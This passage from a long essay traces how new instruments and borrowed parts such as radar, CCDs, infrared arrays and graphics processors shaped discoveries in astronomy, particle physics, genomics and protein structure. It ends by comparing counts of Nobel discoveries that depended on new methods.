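It is 0.5 for pulsars close together in the sky, −0.14 for pulsars 90° apart and 0.25 for pulsars on opposite sides.

In 2023 four analyses by groups around the world found evidence of this pattern, at significance levels from about 2 to 4.6σ. Physicists usually require 5σ for a detection, a level that chance alone would reach less than once in three million tries. *Stochastic gravitational-wave background search using data from five pulsar timing arrays* (Yu and Allen, 2025) combines data on 121 pulsars and reports 3.3 to 4.3σ, depending on the statistic. The paper describes this as the strongest evidence so far, but not a detection.

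Yu and Allen point out that data from the MeerKAT array in South Africa gave either high significance or none, depending on how astronomers modelled the noise. Thin gas between the stars and wind from the Sun also delay the pulses, by amounts that depend on the radio frequency. Agarwal, Agazie and colleagues (2026), in *The NANOGrav 15 yr Data Set*, modelled these delays separately for each of the 67 pulsars in a North American array. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit models with and without the Hellings–Downs pattern, rose about eightfold to 1,571, but the significance rose only from 3.16 to 3.32σ. With the better models, astronomers could also search about three times as much space for individual pairs of black holes. Observations of pulsars thus helped correct the detector made from pulsars, which is close to what Chang calls self-correction.

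Tahbildar, Vara and colleagues (2026), in *The Indian Pulsar Timing Array Data Release 2*, found no signal in up to 7.2 years of data on 27 pulsars. Their upper limit of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ is more than ten times the strength that other groups report, so the result does not contradict those groups' findings. Their simulations suggest that the array needs at least ten years of data. In early 2026 an international collaboration was preparing a combined dataset of more than 100 pulsars.

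### Galaxy clusters as lenses

Gravity bends light, so a cluster of galaxies can magnify whatever lies behind it. A source directly behind a compact mass M appears as a ring with an angular radius of

θ = √(4GM / c²D)

where G is the gravitational constant. D is the distance to the mass times the distance to the source, divided by the distance between them. For a mass of 100 trillion Suns and a D of 3.3 billion light-years, θ is about 29 arcseconds.

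Fritz Zwicky suggested in 1937 that astronomers could use gravitational lensing to see more distant galaxies, and they identified the first arcs of magnified light in galaxy clusters in the 1980s. If a cluster makes a faint galaxy ten times brighter, a telescope might need an exposure 100 times as long to see it equally well without the lensing. In 2022, astronomers using the Hubble Space Telescope reported a single star, magnified at least a thousandfold, whose light had travelled for 12.9 billion years.

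Astronomers can't choose where a cluster points, and its uneven mass distorts the image. To work out a galaxy's true brightness, they have to map the cluster's mass, most of which is invisible, and different maps can give different magnifications. Clusters have influenced where astronomers point their telescopes more than how they build them.

### Growth in radio sensitivity

Ekers (2009), in *Big and Small*, estimates that radio telescopes had become 100,000 times more sensitive since 1940, doubling in sensitivity every three years. At that rate, a 100,000-fold increase takes about 50 years. Hopkins, Ekers and colleagues (1997) had already given both figures, and Ekers repeated them in 2012. By then, 72 years of growth at that rate would have produced a 17-million-fold increase, so either growth had slowed or the figures were out of date.

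The weakest signal that a radio telescope can detect is proportional to

T / (A √(Δν t))

where T measures the noise in the system, A is the collecting area, Δν is the range of frequencies received and t is the observing time. Hopkins and colleagues thought the next big increase in sensitivity had to come from a collecting area of about a million square metres, some 75 times the VLA's, because better receivers could not supply it. But an upgrade later made the VLA 5 to 20 times more sensitive with the same dishes. Much of this came from widening the frequency range about 80-fold, which alone improves sensitivity by a factor of about nine.

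Astronomers contributed interferometry and methods of calibration, and they designed many of the dishes. But radar, transistor amplifiers and computers came from outside astronomy, and discoveries about the sky had little direct effect on sensitivity. They did more to improve position measurements, through the discovery of quasars, and to help persuade governments to pay for larger telescopes. Ekers (2019), in *Paths to discovery in Radio Astronomy*, saw no technical reason for sensitivity to stop growing as long as new technologies keep arriving. Money is another limit, and Ekers had argued ten years earlier that radio astronomy would need international projects to overcome it. The largest of these, the Square Kilometre Array, should be three to four times more sensitive than any other telescope in the southern hemisphere, according to *The SKAO Pulsar Timing Array* (2025).

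## Instrument parts that came from other industries

People outside radio astronomy developed the radar, transistors and computers that improved radio telescopes. Other instruments have gained as much from parts whose development was paid for by armies, telephone companies and computer game makers. These outside contributions limit how much of an instrument's progress can be explained by the science it made possible.

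### Wartime radar

A radar set sends out radio pulses and detects their faint echoes from aircraft. Without the transmitter, its large aerial and sensitive receiver make a small radio telescope. In 1942, before astronomers had adopted this equipment, James Hey, a physicist working for the British Army, investigated what looked like German jamming of Army radar sets and found that the noise came from the Sun.

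After the Second World War, radio astronomers got military radar equipment cheaply. Bernard Lovell took army radar sets to Jodrell Bank, near Manchester, at the end of 1945. In 1951, Graham Smith at Cambridge used two 7.5-metre dishes from German Würzburg radars to measure the position of the radio source Cygnus A to about one arcminute. Optical astronomers then identified the source as a distant galaxy. Dutch astronomers used another Würzburg dish to map hydrogen in the Milky Way.

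Nuclear physicists benefited from the same connections. Peter Galison's *Physics between war and peace* describes how university physicists after 1945 could suddenly negotiate for new machines with senior army, navy and air force officers. *The relationship between science and technology* (Brooks, 1994) describes astronomy's similar debt to the space programme, which carried telescopes above the air that blocks X-rays and much of the infrared. Brooks thinks governments would probably never have developed space technology for science alone.

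### Charge-coupled devices

A charge-coupled device (CCD) is a silicon chip that stores packets of electric charge and moves them along in rows. Its inventors intended it as computer memory, but astronomers use it as a camera.

In 1969 Jack Morton, a vice-president of Bell Laboratories, was keen on magnetic bubbles, a type of memory that stored data as tiny magnetised spots. There was talk of moving resources to that work from the semiconductor division, and Morton demanded that the division produce a rival device if it wanted to keep its resources. Smith (2009), in *The Invention and Early History of the CCD*, recalls that he and Willard Boyle sketched the charge-coupled device (CCD) on a blackboard on 17 October, in little more than an hour. In this device, each packet of charge sits under a metal electrode, and a stronger voltage on the next electrode pulls it across. Their colleagues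 had a crude version working within a week.

Light also frees electrons in silicon, so the chip could record a picture as a pattern of charge. Smith's department was already developing a camera tube for the Picturephone, a video telephone that the parent company, AT&T, expected to sell in huge numbers. The main difficulty was that flaws at the chip's surface trapped some of the charge and released it later, which smeared the image. If a packet loses a fraction ε of its charge at each step, the fraction left after n steps is

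(1 − ε)ⁿ

On a chip of 800 by 800 pixels, the furthest packet of charge moves about 1,600 pixels. If it lost 0.1 per cent of its charge at each pixel, 20 per cent would be left at the end, compared with 98 per cent if it lost 0.001 per cent. Boyle and Smith reduced the losses by storing the charge deeper below the silicon's surface.

NASA researchers learned of the CCD in 1972, according to Holland in *The Revolution in Astronomy Enabled by Charge-Coupled Devices*, and the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory began developing it for planetary probes and the future Hubble Space Telescope. Holland dates the laboratory's first image from a ground-based telescope to 1976, but Sky & Telescope's *Sky on a chip* (1987) gives 1975. *Astronomical imaging applications for CCDs* (1976) describes early results from a 400-by-400-pixel Texas Instruments chip on a 154-centimetre telescope in Arizona, including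 the first clear markings on the disc of Uranus. At Palomar Observatory in California, astronomers using a similar chip detected objects of about magnitude 25.5. These were about six times fainter than the earlier limit with television-type tubes, which Caltech's *The Early History of CCDs at Palomar* gives as about 23.5.

CCDs had an even larger advantage over photographic film. According to Smith, CCDs detect 90 per cent of arriving photons, against 5 per cent for film, so a 1-metre telescope with a CCD records as many photons as a 4.2-metre telescope with film. By 1987 every major telescope had a CCD camera. Astronomers still used photographic plates for surveys because the plates were much bigger than CCDs. A plate from Palomar's survey telescope was about 36 centimetres across and an 800-by-800-pixel CCD was about 1.2 centimetres across, so the plate had nearly 900 times the area.

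Astronomy helped pay for the CCD's development, although no discovery made with a telescope contributed to its invention. In the European Southern Observatory's *50 years of CCDs*, one of its detector specialists says that the Cold War and Hubble strongly drove the development of scientific CCDs, and that CCDs came into use in everyday photography about twenty years after astronomers began using them. Wikipedia's *Charge-coupled device* reports that an American spy satellite launched in December 1976 already carried an 800-by-800 array. Sony's mass production for camcorders came later. Astronomers were therefore early customers who helped improve the chip before it became a cheap consumer product.

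### Infrared arrays

Silicon is useless for most infrared astronomy. A photon can free an electron in a semiconductor only if its energy exceeds the material's band gap E, so the longest wavelength it can detect, in micrometres, is

λ = 1.24 / E

with E in electronvolts. Silicon's gap of 1.12 electronvolts gives a limit of 1.1 micrometres. Indium antimonide, with a gap of about 0.23 when cold, detects wavelengths up to 5.4 micrometres.

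Armies were interested in infrared light because engines glow at those wavelengths. According to the magazine Astronomy (2020), television laboratories developed wartime cameras that could spot aircraft at night by the heat of their exhaust. Later military programmes paid for arrays of infrared detectors, in which tiny bumps of indium connect each detector to a silicon chip that reads its signal.

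Until the 1980s, most infrared astronomers used a single detector and built up an image one point at a time. In 1986 the United Kingdom Infrared Telescope in Hawaii began using a camera with a 58-by-62 grid of detectors made by the Santa Barbara Research Center, a military contractor. The camera measured 3,596 points at once, so it could map a patch of sky about 3,600 times faster than a single detector of the same sensitivity.

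Military sensors look at warm, bright scenes and take many pictures a second, whereas astronomers expose for minutes and may collect only a few photons, so astronomers had to run the infrared arrays colder and build quieter electronics. In *Invisible Connections*, Bud and Cozzens (1992) draw on a study by the sociologist David Edge, who found that competing teams each tuned their arrays to a different niche. Bud and Cozzens think this habit pushes scientific instruments towards the smallest possible market, where no two laboratories want quite the same thing. A company probably wouldn't have developed infrared arrays for such customers, so astronomers depended on military money, as they did for much of adaptive optics.

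### Graphics processors

A computer game on a high-definition screen must calculate the colours of about two million pixels, often sixty times a second. The calculation is much the same for every pixel, and most pixels do not depend on one another. Graphics processors therefore have many simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. In the 1990s and 2000s, people who played games paid for most of the development of these processors.

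Many scientific calculations can be split into parts that a processor can calculate independently. For example, multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, an operation central to physical simulations and neural networks, produces n² independent results. It takes about 2n³ arithmetic operations on 2n² numbers, or about n operations for each number the processor fetches. When n is 1,000, that is enough arithmetic to keep the processor working while more numbers arrive from memory.

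At first, scientists using graphics chips had to write their calculations as instructions for drawing pictures. In 2006 the physicist Zoltan Fodor and colleagues used games hardware to simulate the forces between quarks in the paper *Lattice QCD as a video game*. In 2007 the manufacturer Nvidia released CUDA, software that let people program the chips more directly. By 2010 it was selling versions with error-correcting memory and fast high-precision arithmetic, which games hardly need. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network on two games cards in under a week. The network won a major competition by a wide margin, and AI researchers quickly adopted the chips. Since 2017 Nvidia has also made chips with circuits specifically for multiplying tables of numbers.

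It is hard to tell how much science gained from graphics processors, because so much else in computing improved at the same time. The effect of the first digital computers is easier to study. In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) traced 2,200 installations at 184 American universities up to 1970. Similar universities often got their first computer years apart, partly because a UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951 and some universities had to wait for a donation. They compared fields that had relied on hand calculation with fields that had not, at universities with and without a computer.

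Ten years after a computer arrived at a university, the calculation-heavy fields of the physical sciences were publishing about 15 per cent more than they otherwise would have, relative to the other fields, and their papers received about 22 per cent more citations. Citation rates in the two groups of fields were indistinguishable before the computers came, which counts against the possibility that universities bought them because the calculation-heavy fields were already on the rise. Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that scientists already had the ideas but lacked the means to carry them out. In 1922, for example, Lewis Fry Richardson had set out how to calculate the weather, but nobody could do it at a useful scale until computers took over the work around 1950.

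### Scientists who build their own instruments

Eric von Hippel's well-known 1976 study, *The Dominant Role of Users in the Scientific Instrument Innovation Process*, provides contrary evidence. Von Hippel, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined 111 innovations in four types of instrument: gas chromatographs, nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometers, ultraviolet spectrophotometers and transmission electron microscopes. He used publications and interviews to find out who had first built and used each innovation. He counted an innovation as the user's if a scientist had built and used it before any company sold it.

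Users were responsible for 77 per cent of the innovations whose origin von Hippel could establish. They built the first example of each of the four instruments, and made 82 per cent of the major improvements and 70 per cent of the minor ones. Manufacturers usually redesigned a scientist's prototype to make it reliable and easy to produce, and then sold it.

Brooks quotes a 1972 survey of physics that describes the same sequence in chemistry. A few chemists build their own version of a new device and show what it can do. Companies then sell models that may perform better or worse than the homemade ones but are easier to use and much more reliable. These commercial models transform the field. Martin and Mody, in *Tools in Materials Research*, find that experimenters in early materials research were often toolmakers too, and that standard, ready-made instruments became steadily more common from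 the mid-twentieth century.

Manufacturers do more of the inventing where there is more money to be made. Riggs and von Hippel (1994), in *Incentives to Innovate and the Sources of Innovation*, studied 64 innovations in two methods of identifying the chemical elements on a surface. Users tended to develop the scientifically important ones, while manufacturers tended to develop the commercially important ones.

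Von Hippel's 1976 result is compatible with the history of the CCD because he studied who first improved a complete instrument, not where its components came from. By this standard, an astronomer who puts a Texas Instruments chip behind a telescope is an inventive user, even though the chip came from another industry. A user's invention also doesn't have to close an instrument loop, since a chemist can improve a spectrometer with ideas that did not come from spectrometry. The study does show that scientists are often the ones who see how an outside part could be used.

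### From the physics laboratory to the factory

Parts and techniques also move from science to industry. In *Scientific instrumentation and university research*, Rosenberg (1994) argues that economists have neglected new instruments as a product of university research, and that basic research has commonly affected the economy through them. Rosenberg presents this as a preliminary outline and does not measure the size of the effect.

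Brooks quotes an earlier paper in which Rosenberg describes research tools becoming production tools in private industry. Brooks's examples include high vacuum, scanning electron microscopes, industrial refrigeration and the superconducting magnets in MRI scanners. The ion implanter is one such tool. It is in effect a small particle accelerator that fires charged atoms, such as boron or phosphorus, into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, a treatment called doping. *Ion Implantation in Silicon Technology* (The Industrial Physicist, 2003) reports that chip makers were by then using ion implantation for almost all the doping in silicon circuits.

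The chips that physicists buy from industry therefore depend on techniques that industry took from physics. If an instrument loop can be this large, nearly everything in modern technology belongs to one, so it is more informative to ask what a particular part needed at each stage of its development and who supplied it.

### Invention, mass production and adaptation

A part has to be invented, someone has to learn to make it reliably in quantity, and someone has to adapt it to the instrument. Different people often did each of these, with different sources of money:

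| Part | Invention | Production in quantity | Adaptation to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar dishes and receivers | military laboratories | wartime factories | radio astronomers |
| CCD | a telephone company, for computer memory | chip makers, for satellites and later camcorders | NASA, its suppliers and observatories |
| Infrared array | military contractors | military contractors, in small numbers | individual teams of astronomers |
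| Graphics processor | chip companies, for games and other graphics | chip companies, mainly for games | physicists and AI researchers, then Nvidia |
| Most innovations in von Hippel's sample | scientists who used the instrument | instrument makers | the same scientists |

The science an instrument makes possible can contribute at any stage of a part's development. Studies of gas discharges led to better radio tubes, which the radio industry mass-produced. Low-temperature physicists discovered superconductivity, an accelerator laboratory paid manufacturers to learn to make superconducting magnet wire in bulk, and hospitals became the main customers. The magnet's success therefore depended on physics for the invention and medicine for most of the sales.

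Adaptation usually costs far less than the other stages, but without it a memory chip would not have become an astronomical camera. The price of a part depends mostly on how many are made. CCDs and graphics processors became cheap because millions of people bought camcorders and games. The infrared arrays astronomers use never had a market like that, and they still cost far more per pixel than CCDs.

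## Instruments that produce more data than people can analyse

Better detectors can leave scientists with more observations than they have time to examine. Well before computers, in the 1880s, astronomers at Harvard College Observatory began putting a prism in front of a telescope, so that one photographic plate recorded the spectra of many stars. The observatory's director, Edward Pickering, hired women to study the plates. One of them, Annie Jump Cannon, classified about 225,000 stars between 1911 and 1915, or roughly 5,000 a month. Another, Henrietta Leavitt, noticed that among certain pulsating stars the brighter ones pulsed more slowly, which gave astronomers a way to measure the distances to other galaxies.

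Particle physicists had the same problem with bubble chambers, in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles in a liquid. CERN's largest chamber produced 6.3 million photographs between 1973 and 1984. Laboratories trained scanners, many of them women without physics degrees, to look for patterns that physicists had specified. Laboratories kept the film, so physicists could go back and look for something else, which they usually cannot do at the LHC.

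### What the LHC throws away

Bunches of protons cross up to about 30 million times a second in CMS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose detectors. Recording each crossing takes about a megabyte, so recording all of them would produce up to about 30 terabytes a second.

A trigger is a system that decides which crossings to keep while the detector is running. The first stage in CMS consists of custom electronics that decide within about 4 microseconds, using only the energy measurements and the muon detectors. It passes on 100,000 events a second, which is as fast as the detector can send out its full data. Computers then examine each event more closely. In 2018 they could spend about 0.6 seconds on each one. The rates for that year come from the CMS Collaboration (2024), in *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment via data scouting*, apart from the first two data volumes,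 which assume a megabyte per event:

| Stage | Events per second | Data per second |
|---|---|---|
| Beam crossings | about 30 million | about 30 terabytes |
| After the first stage | 100,000 | about 100 gigabytes |
| Kept in full and processed at once | 1,000 | 1 gigabyte |
| Kept in full and processed later | 3,000 | 2 gigabytes |
| Kept as a short summary | 5,000 | 0.04 gigabytes |

*Particle-Based Representation Learning for Anomaly Detection in the CMS High-Level Trigger* (Moallemi, 2026) gives a more recent output rate of about 9,000 events a second, or roughly one crossing in 3,000.

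Physicists design most trigger rules to select signs they expect, such as a very energetic muon or jet (a narrow spray of particles). A light particle that interacts weakly would leave low-energy debris, which ordinary collisions also produce in huge amounts. Lowering the energy threshold enough to catch it would let through more events than the system can handle. Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that nobody can recover an event the trigger has rejected.

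CMS physicists have two partial remedies, though neither can recover an event that the trigger's first stage has rejected. In data parking, they store extra events and process them later, when computers are free. In data scouting, they keep only the trigger's own quick summary of an event. *Dark sector searches with the CMS experiment* (2024) reports that one kind of scouting cut the size of an event to about 15 kilobytes. Physicists could then accept events whose jets had a combined sideways momentum as low as 410 GeV, down from 1,050 GeV. But if a scouting event looks interesting, they have no raw data to return to.

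### Looking for anything unusual

CMS therefore also runs two neural networks in the first stage to look for unusual events of any kind. AXOL1TL uses a list of the muons, jets and other objects in an event, while CICADA uses the pattern of energy in the detector before the electronics have sorted it into objects.

Both networks are based on autoencoders. An autoencoder squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Since 2025, AXOL1TL's score for an event has been

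Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where the xᵢ are the measured quantities and the xᵢ′ are the rebuilt ones. Physicists train the networks on randomly recorded collisions, nearly all of them ordinary. The networks become good at rebuilding ordinary events and do badly on strange ones, so a high score means that an event is unlike the training data, whatever the reason.

In 2024 the two networks selected more than four billion events, according to Vami. Events that no other rule would have kept made up less than 1 per cent of the first stage's output. As of mid-2026, CMS had not yet searched these events for new particles. A search of older recordings, from 2016 to 2018, used five anomaly-detection methods and found nothing above 2.9σ. In a test on real data, one of these methods rediscovered the top quark without a description of what to look for. But in simulations all five were less sensitive than a search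 designed for the specific particle.

The networks may also do little to catch the low-energy events that ordinary triggers miss. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) found that the networks tend to give higher scores to events with many objects. A light particle that decayed into two slow muons would not stand out in that way.

ATLAS, the LHC's other general-purpose experiment, has a similar trigger called GELATO. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that its first stage was selecting one event a second and its second stage one every ten seconds, compared with targets of 500 and 10 a second. ATLAS physicists trained it on collisions from 2024, so the detector's earlier data help determine what it records next. This comes close to an instrument loop with a cycle time of a year or two, but falls short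 because a sample of ordinary collisions is not really a discovery and neural networks came from outside particle physics.

### Seven million alerts a night

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile collects about 10 terabytes of data a night, as much as CMS would produce in a third of a second without a trigger. Astronomers can keep all of it, but they struggle to react in time, because an exploding star may change within hours and other telescopes have to observe it before it changes.

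The Vera C. Rubin Observatory began its ten-year survey of the southern sky on 30 June 2026. Its camera takes an 8-gigabyte image about every 40 seconds. Software subtracts an older picture of the same patch of sky, which leaves only what has changed, and issues a public alert for each change within about two minutes. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Prompt Processing System* (Findeisen, Lim et al., 2026) describes a system designed for up to 10,000 alerts per image and 10 million a night. The observatory expects up to seven million a night. A person looking at one alert a second, without a break, would need 81 days to get through seven million.

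The Rubin Observatory's actual output varies a great deal. The first public night, 24 February 2026, produced 800,000 alerts. Its *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) reports that the telescope had just reopened after eleven nights of repairs to the camera's cooling system. The software found 23,301 changes in the 17 images it processed that week, or about 1,400 per image.

Programs called brokers receive the alerts, compare them with existing catalogues and sort them, often with machine learning. An older system could handle only about a million alerts a night, according to the *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026), so astronomers wrote new systems for Rubin.

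The automation can fail for ordinary reasons. For part of the testing period in 2025, the alert system processed only 73 per cent of Rubin's images. It missed 22 per cent because a copy of a database was out of date. Astronomers could process those images later, but by then any short-lived event would have faded.

Errors in sorting telescope alerts can be hard to spot. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) describes a test on eleven nights of Rubin alerts, in which the main false candidates were stars. A star that varies in brightness can trigger several alerts in one night, which together look like a slow-moving asteroid. In six weeks of early observations, Rubin found more than 11,000 new asteroids, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026). Other telescopes have to check the real candidates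 and have limited time, so sorting the alerts faster moves the bottleneck back to observing.

### Sequencing became cheaper faster than computing

Most DNA sequencing machines read fragments about 150 letters long. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, and laboratories usually read each position about 30 times to catch errors. That takes around 600 million fragments and produces roughly 100 gigabytes of data. Software matches the fragments to a reference genome and lists the differences, typically four to five million. A doctor trying to explain a rare disease may be looking for only one or two of them. A large modern machine can sequence more than 20,000 genomes a year, producing about 2 million gigabytes of data.

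The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked what sequencing a genome costs. The last column shows what would have happened if the cost had halved every two years, a common rule of thumb for computing:

| Date | Cost per genome | Cost if halved every two years |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $7 million | $12 million |
| January 2012 | $7,700 | $2.7 million |
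| May 2022 | $525 | $74,000 |

For the first six years, sequencing costs fell only slightly faster than computing costs. Then laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Between late 2007 and early 2012, the amount of sequencing a dollar could buy rose about 900-fold, while the amount of computing it could buy rose about fourfold. The institute's figures leave out most of the cost of analysis. In 2010 the American geneticist Elaine Mardis raised the prospect of a $1,000 genome that needed $100,000 of analysis.

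The cheap machines also depended on the expensive ones. Fragments of 150 letters are hard to assemble from scratch but fairly easy to match to a finished genome, and the Human Genome Project had used the older machines to produce one by 2003. Within only a few years, the older machines' results were helping to make the newer ones useful, because the software needs the reference genome to interpret the new machines' reads.

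### How measured structures trained AlphaFold

Sequencing has left biologists with far more protein sequences than structures. They can read the order of a protein's amino acids from its gene, but not the shape into which the chain folds. Kohli (2026) writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that measuring one shape can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kohli leads the science programme at Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

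AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, was trained on well over 100,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. Biologists had measured most of them with X-rays and some with electron microscopes. Measuring 100,000 structures again would cost $10 billion, at $100,000 each.

The network also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably neighbours. AlphaFold uses such evidence to estimate how the amino acids are arranged, places the atoms, and runs the result through the network again to refine it. During training, software compared each prediction with the measured structure and adjusted the network to reduce the error.

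A contest called CASP tests such programs on structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so no program can have been trained on them. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's typical error was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best entrant's was nearly three times as large. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold soon helped X-ray crystallographers interpret their own data. Their detectors record the brightness of each diffracted beam but not its phase (its position in the wave cycle), and they need both to work out a structure. A good guess at the structure supplies approximate phases. In 2020 Andrei Lupas's group in Germany used an AlphaFold prediction to solve, in about half an hour, a structure it had failed to solve for a decade. AlphaFold had been trained on earlier X-ray structures, so X-ray results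 were helping people interpret new X-ray data 49 years after the archive opened. The machine learning and the processors came from outside crystallography.

Kohli says that how proteins move and what they do are still open problems. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one shape, but many proteins switch between several as they work, and parts of some have no fixed shape. Its predictions are also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. Biologists still need experiments to find out how a particular mutation or drug changes a protein. They have no archive of measured movements on the scale of the Protein Data Bank, so repeating AlphaFold's success with movement may require decades of new data, or a method that needs less of it.

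### AI that designs instruments

AI can also propose better instruments before there are any data. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for new layouts for detectors like LIGO. They began with a grid of mirrors, beam splitters, lasers and sources of squeezed light. By changing numbers such as the reflectivity of a mirror or the distance between two parts, they could turn this grid into a vast range of detectors.

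A simulator calculated how well each design would detect signals from a chosen kind of event, such as a supernova or a merger of neutron stars. The program then adjusted the design's parameters to improve the result, repeated this from many starting points, and finally removed parts that made little difference. It used numerical optimisation rather than a neural network trained on data.

The search produced more than 50 designs that, for particular signals, outperformed an optimised version of Voyager, a proposed LIGO upgrade. All of these results come from simulations. Nobody has built a full-size detector from any of the designs, and doing so would require kilometres of vacuum pipe. Laboratories have built some of the smaller experiments that Krenn's programs proposed. In 2018, for example, physicists in Vienna used one that fitted on a laboratory table to entangle three photons in a more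 complex way than anyone had managed before.

Physicists also want to know why a design works before they spend money on it. Krenn and Champion (2026) report in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that working this out usually takes weeks. In 2021 Krenn's group introduced a program called Theseus, which represents quantum-optics experiments as simple graphs and removes their unnecessary parts. Physicists could then recognise the idea behind one solution and apply it to a harder problem without another search.

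In August 2026, Nature's *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* argued that helping to design instruments might be AI's most important contribution to science, because new instruments have often led to breakthroughs. Kohli makes a similar case for GNoME, a DeepMind system that predicted 380,000 stable materials. Some of these materials might lead to better technology, but chemists still have to make and test them.

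The argument is most convincing where people can simulate an instrument accurately but lack a good design. Often the obstacle was something else. Scherzer's correctors for electron lenses and Caves's squeezed light for gravitational-wave detectors were both proposed decades before they improved an instrument. A program that proposed the correctors sooner would not have supplied the computers they needed. AI might speed up the engineering too, but the LIGO search dealt only with the layout. So far AlphaFold has had a much larger effect on science than any instrument an AI has designed. It came from analysing old measurements, although biologists now use it as an instrument.

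## How many major discoveries depended on new instruments

Several researchers have taken a long list of major discoveries, usually Nobel Prizes, and counted how many depended on new instruments. They did this to avoid picking only cases that show instruments leading to discoveries. Their figures differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

### Krauss's 761 discoveries

Alexander Krauss, who studies how science works, has made the largest count. Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, took all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in the sciences or economics from 1901 to 2022. He added 228 more from seven books that list the 100 greatest scientists or discoveries. He then used the main publication behind each discovery to record how the discoverers had worked:

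| Approach | Share of the 761 discoveries |
|---|---|
| Made observations | 94% |
| Tested a hypothesis | 81% |
| Ran an experiment | 75% |
| Did all three | 71% |
| Used a sophisticated method or instrument | 100% |

Krauss concludes that major discoveries share the use of sophisticated tools, not the sequence of observation, hypothesis and experiment that textbooks call the scientific method.

The 100 per cent figure follows almost automatically from Krauss's definition of a sophisticated tool as one that extends people's senses or mental abilities, which includes mathematics and statistics. The Nash equilibrium in game theory and Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes therefore both count as discoveries made with a tool. It is hard to think of a modern discovery in physics or economics that would not meet this definition. Statistical methods alone appear in 62 per cent of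 the discoveries.

At most 94 per cent of the discoveries in Krauss's figures used instruments in the narrower sense, because the other 6 per cent involved neither observation nor experiment. The true share could be much lower, since statistics may have been the only tool in some of the remaining cases. A discovery can also use an instrument without depending on a new one. Chemists weigh things in most of their experiments, but few of their discoveries had to wait for a better balance. Haussecker and Chao counted physics prizes only if accelerators were explicitly credited, and arrived at just 28 per cent.

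Krauss also has no comparison group. Little-known papers use statistics and spectrometers too, so the count cannot show that tools made the major discoveries different.

### Method and theory in the Nobel Prizes

Anthony Greenwald, a psychologist at the University of Washington, came to the subject because experiments so rarely settled arguments between psychological theories. Of 13 long-running disputes that he examined, only one had clearly ended, and brain imaging had ended it. To see how other sciences made progress, Greenwald (2012), in *There Is Nothing So Theoretical as a Good Method*, read the citations and press releases for 77 Nobel awards from 1991 to 2011 and classified each as a contribution to method or to theory:

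| Field | Method | Theory | Share for method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| Chemistry | 22 | 4 | 85% |
| Medicine | 21 | 2 | 91% |
| Total | 63 | 14 | 82% |

Greenwald did all the coding alone and split two difficult awards evenly between the categories.

With only two categories, "method" covers almost anything that is not a theory. In Greenwald's notes on the individual awards, the methods include the discoveries of fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), the accelerating expansion of the universe, and giant magnetoresistance, in which a magnetic field greatly changes the electrical resistance of thin layers of metal. *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026), however, uses the original papers on fullerenes and giant magnetoresistance as examples of papers that are not about methods. Krauss classifies only 149 of the 533 Nobel-winning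 discoveries (28 per cent) as methods. The two counts also cover different periods, but the definitions probably explain most of the gap between 28 and 82 per cent.

Greenwald judged that 71 per cent of the method awards were for methods the laureates had created, and the rest for clever use of existing ones. New methods therefore account for about 58 per cent of all 77 awards.

The press releases often explained how laureates had used existing theory to design their methods, so Greenwald does not claim that method matters more than theory. An older example is Albert Michelson, who won the 1907 physics prize for precise optical instruments intended partly to detect the aether. His result counted against the aether, but he probably would not have built that apparatus without the theory. Greenwald found that, just as often, a new method produced data that nobody had imagined and that theorists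 then had to explain.

### Which came first, the theory or the observation

The philosopher Samuel Schindler looked at the order of events. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, went through the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024, which honoured 71 separate achievements. Of these, 27 were instruments or techniques, 10 were general contributions to theory and one was climate modelling. The other 33 were discoveries of a new kind of thing, such as a particle, or of a new property. Schindler divided these 33 by whether theory had led physicists to expect them:

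| Order of events | Discoveries | Median time between the two | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, then explained | 19 | 1 year | the tau, a heavy relative of the electron |
| Predicted, then observed | 14 | 38 years | the Higgs boson |

In most cases, physicists observed a phenomenon before they could explain it. The explanation usually followed quickly, although superconductivity went unexplained for 46 years.

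Schindler's explanation for the 38-year delay is that the necessary experiments can be very hard to build, as the LHC was. If so, the timing of a discovery often depended on the instrument, even though theory had already shown what to look for. Schindler adds that the Nobel committee may prefer discoveries that needed an especially difficult experiment, which would make the typical wait look longer than it is.

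Some cases are hard to classify. In 1967 James Bjorken predicted a pattern in the way electrons scatter off protons, which physicists now regard as the first good evidence for quarks. Experimenters at Stanford found the pattern in 1968 without using the prediction, and asked Bjorken for help only afterwards. Schindler counts this as "observed first", which makes sense for a study of what led people to a discovery, but it means the category includes some things that a theorist had already predicted.

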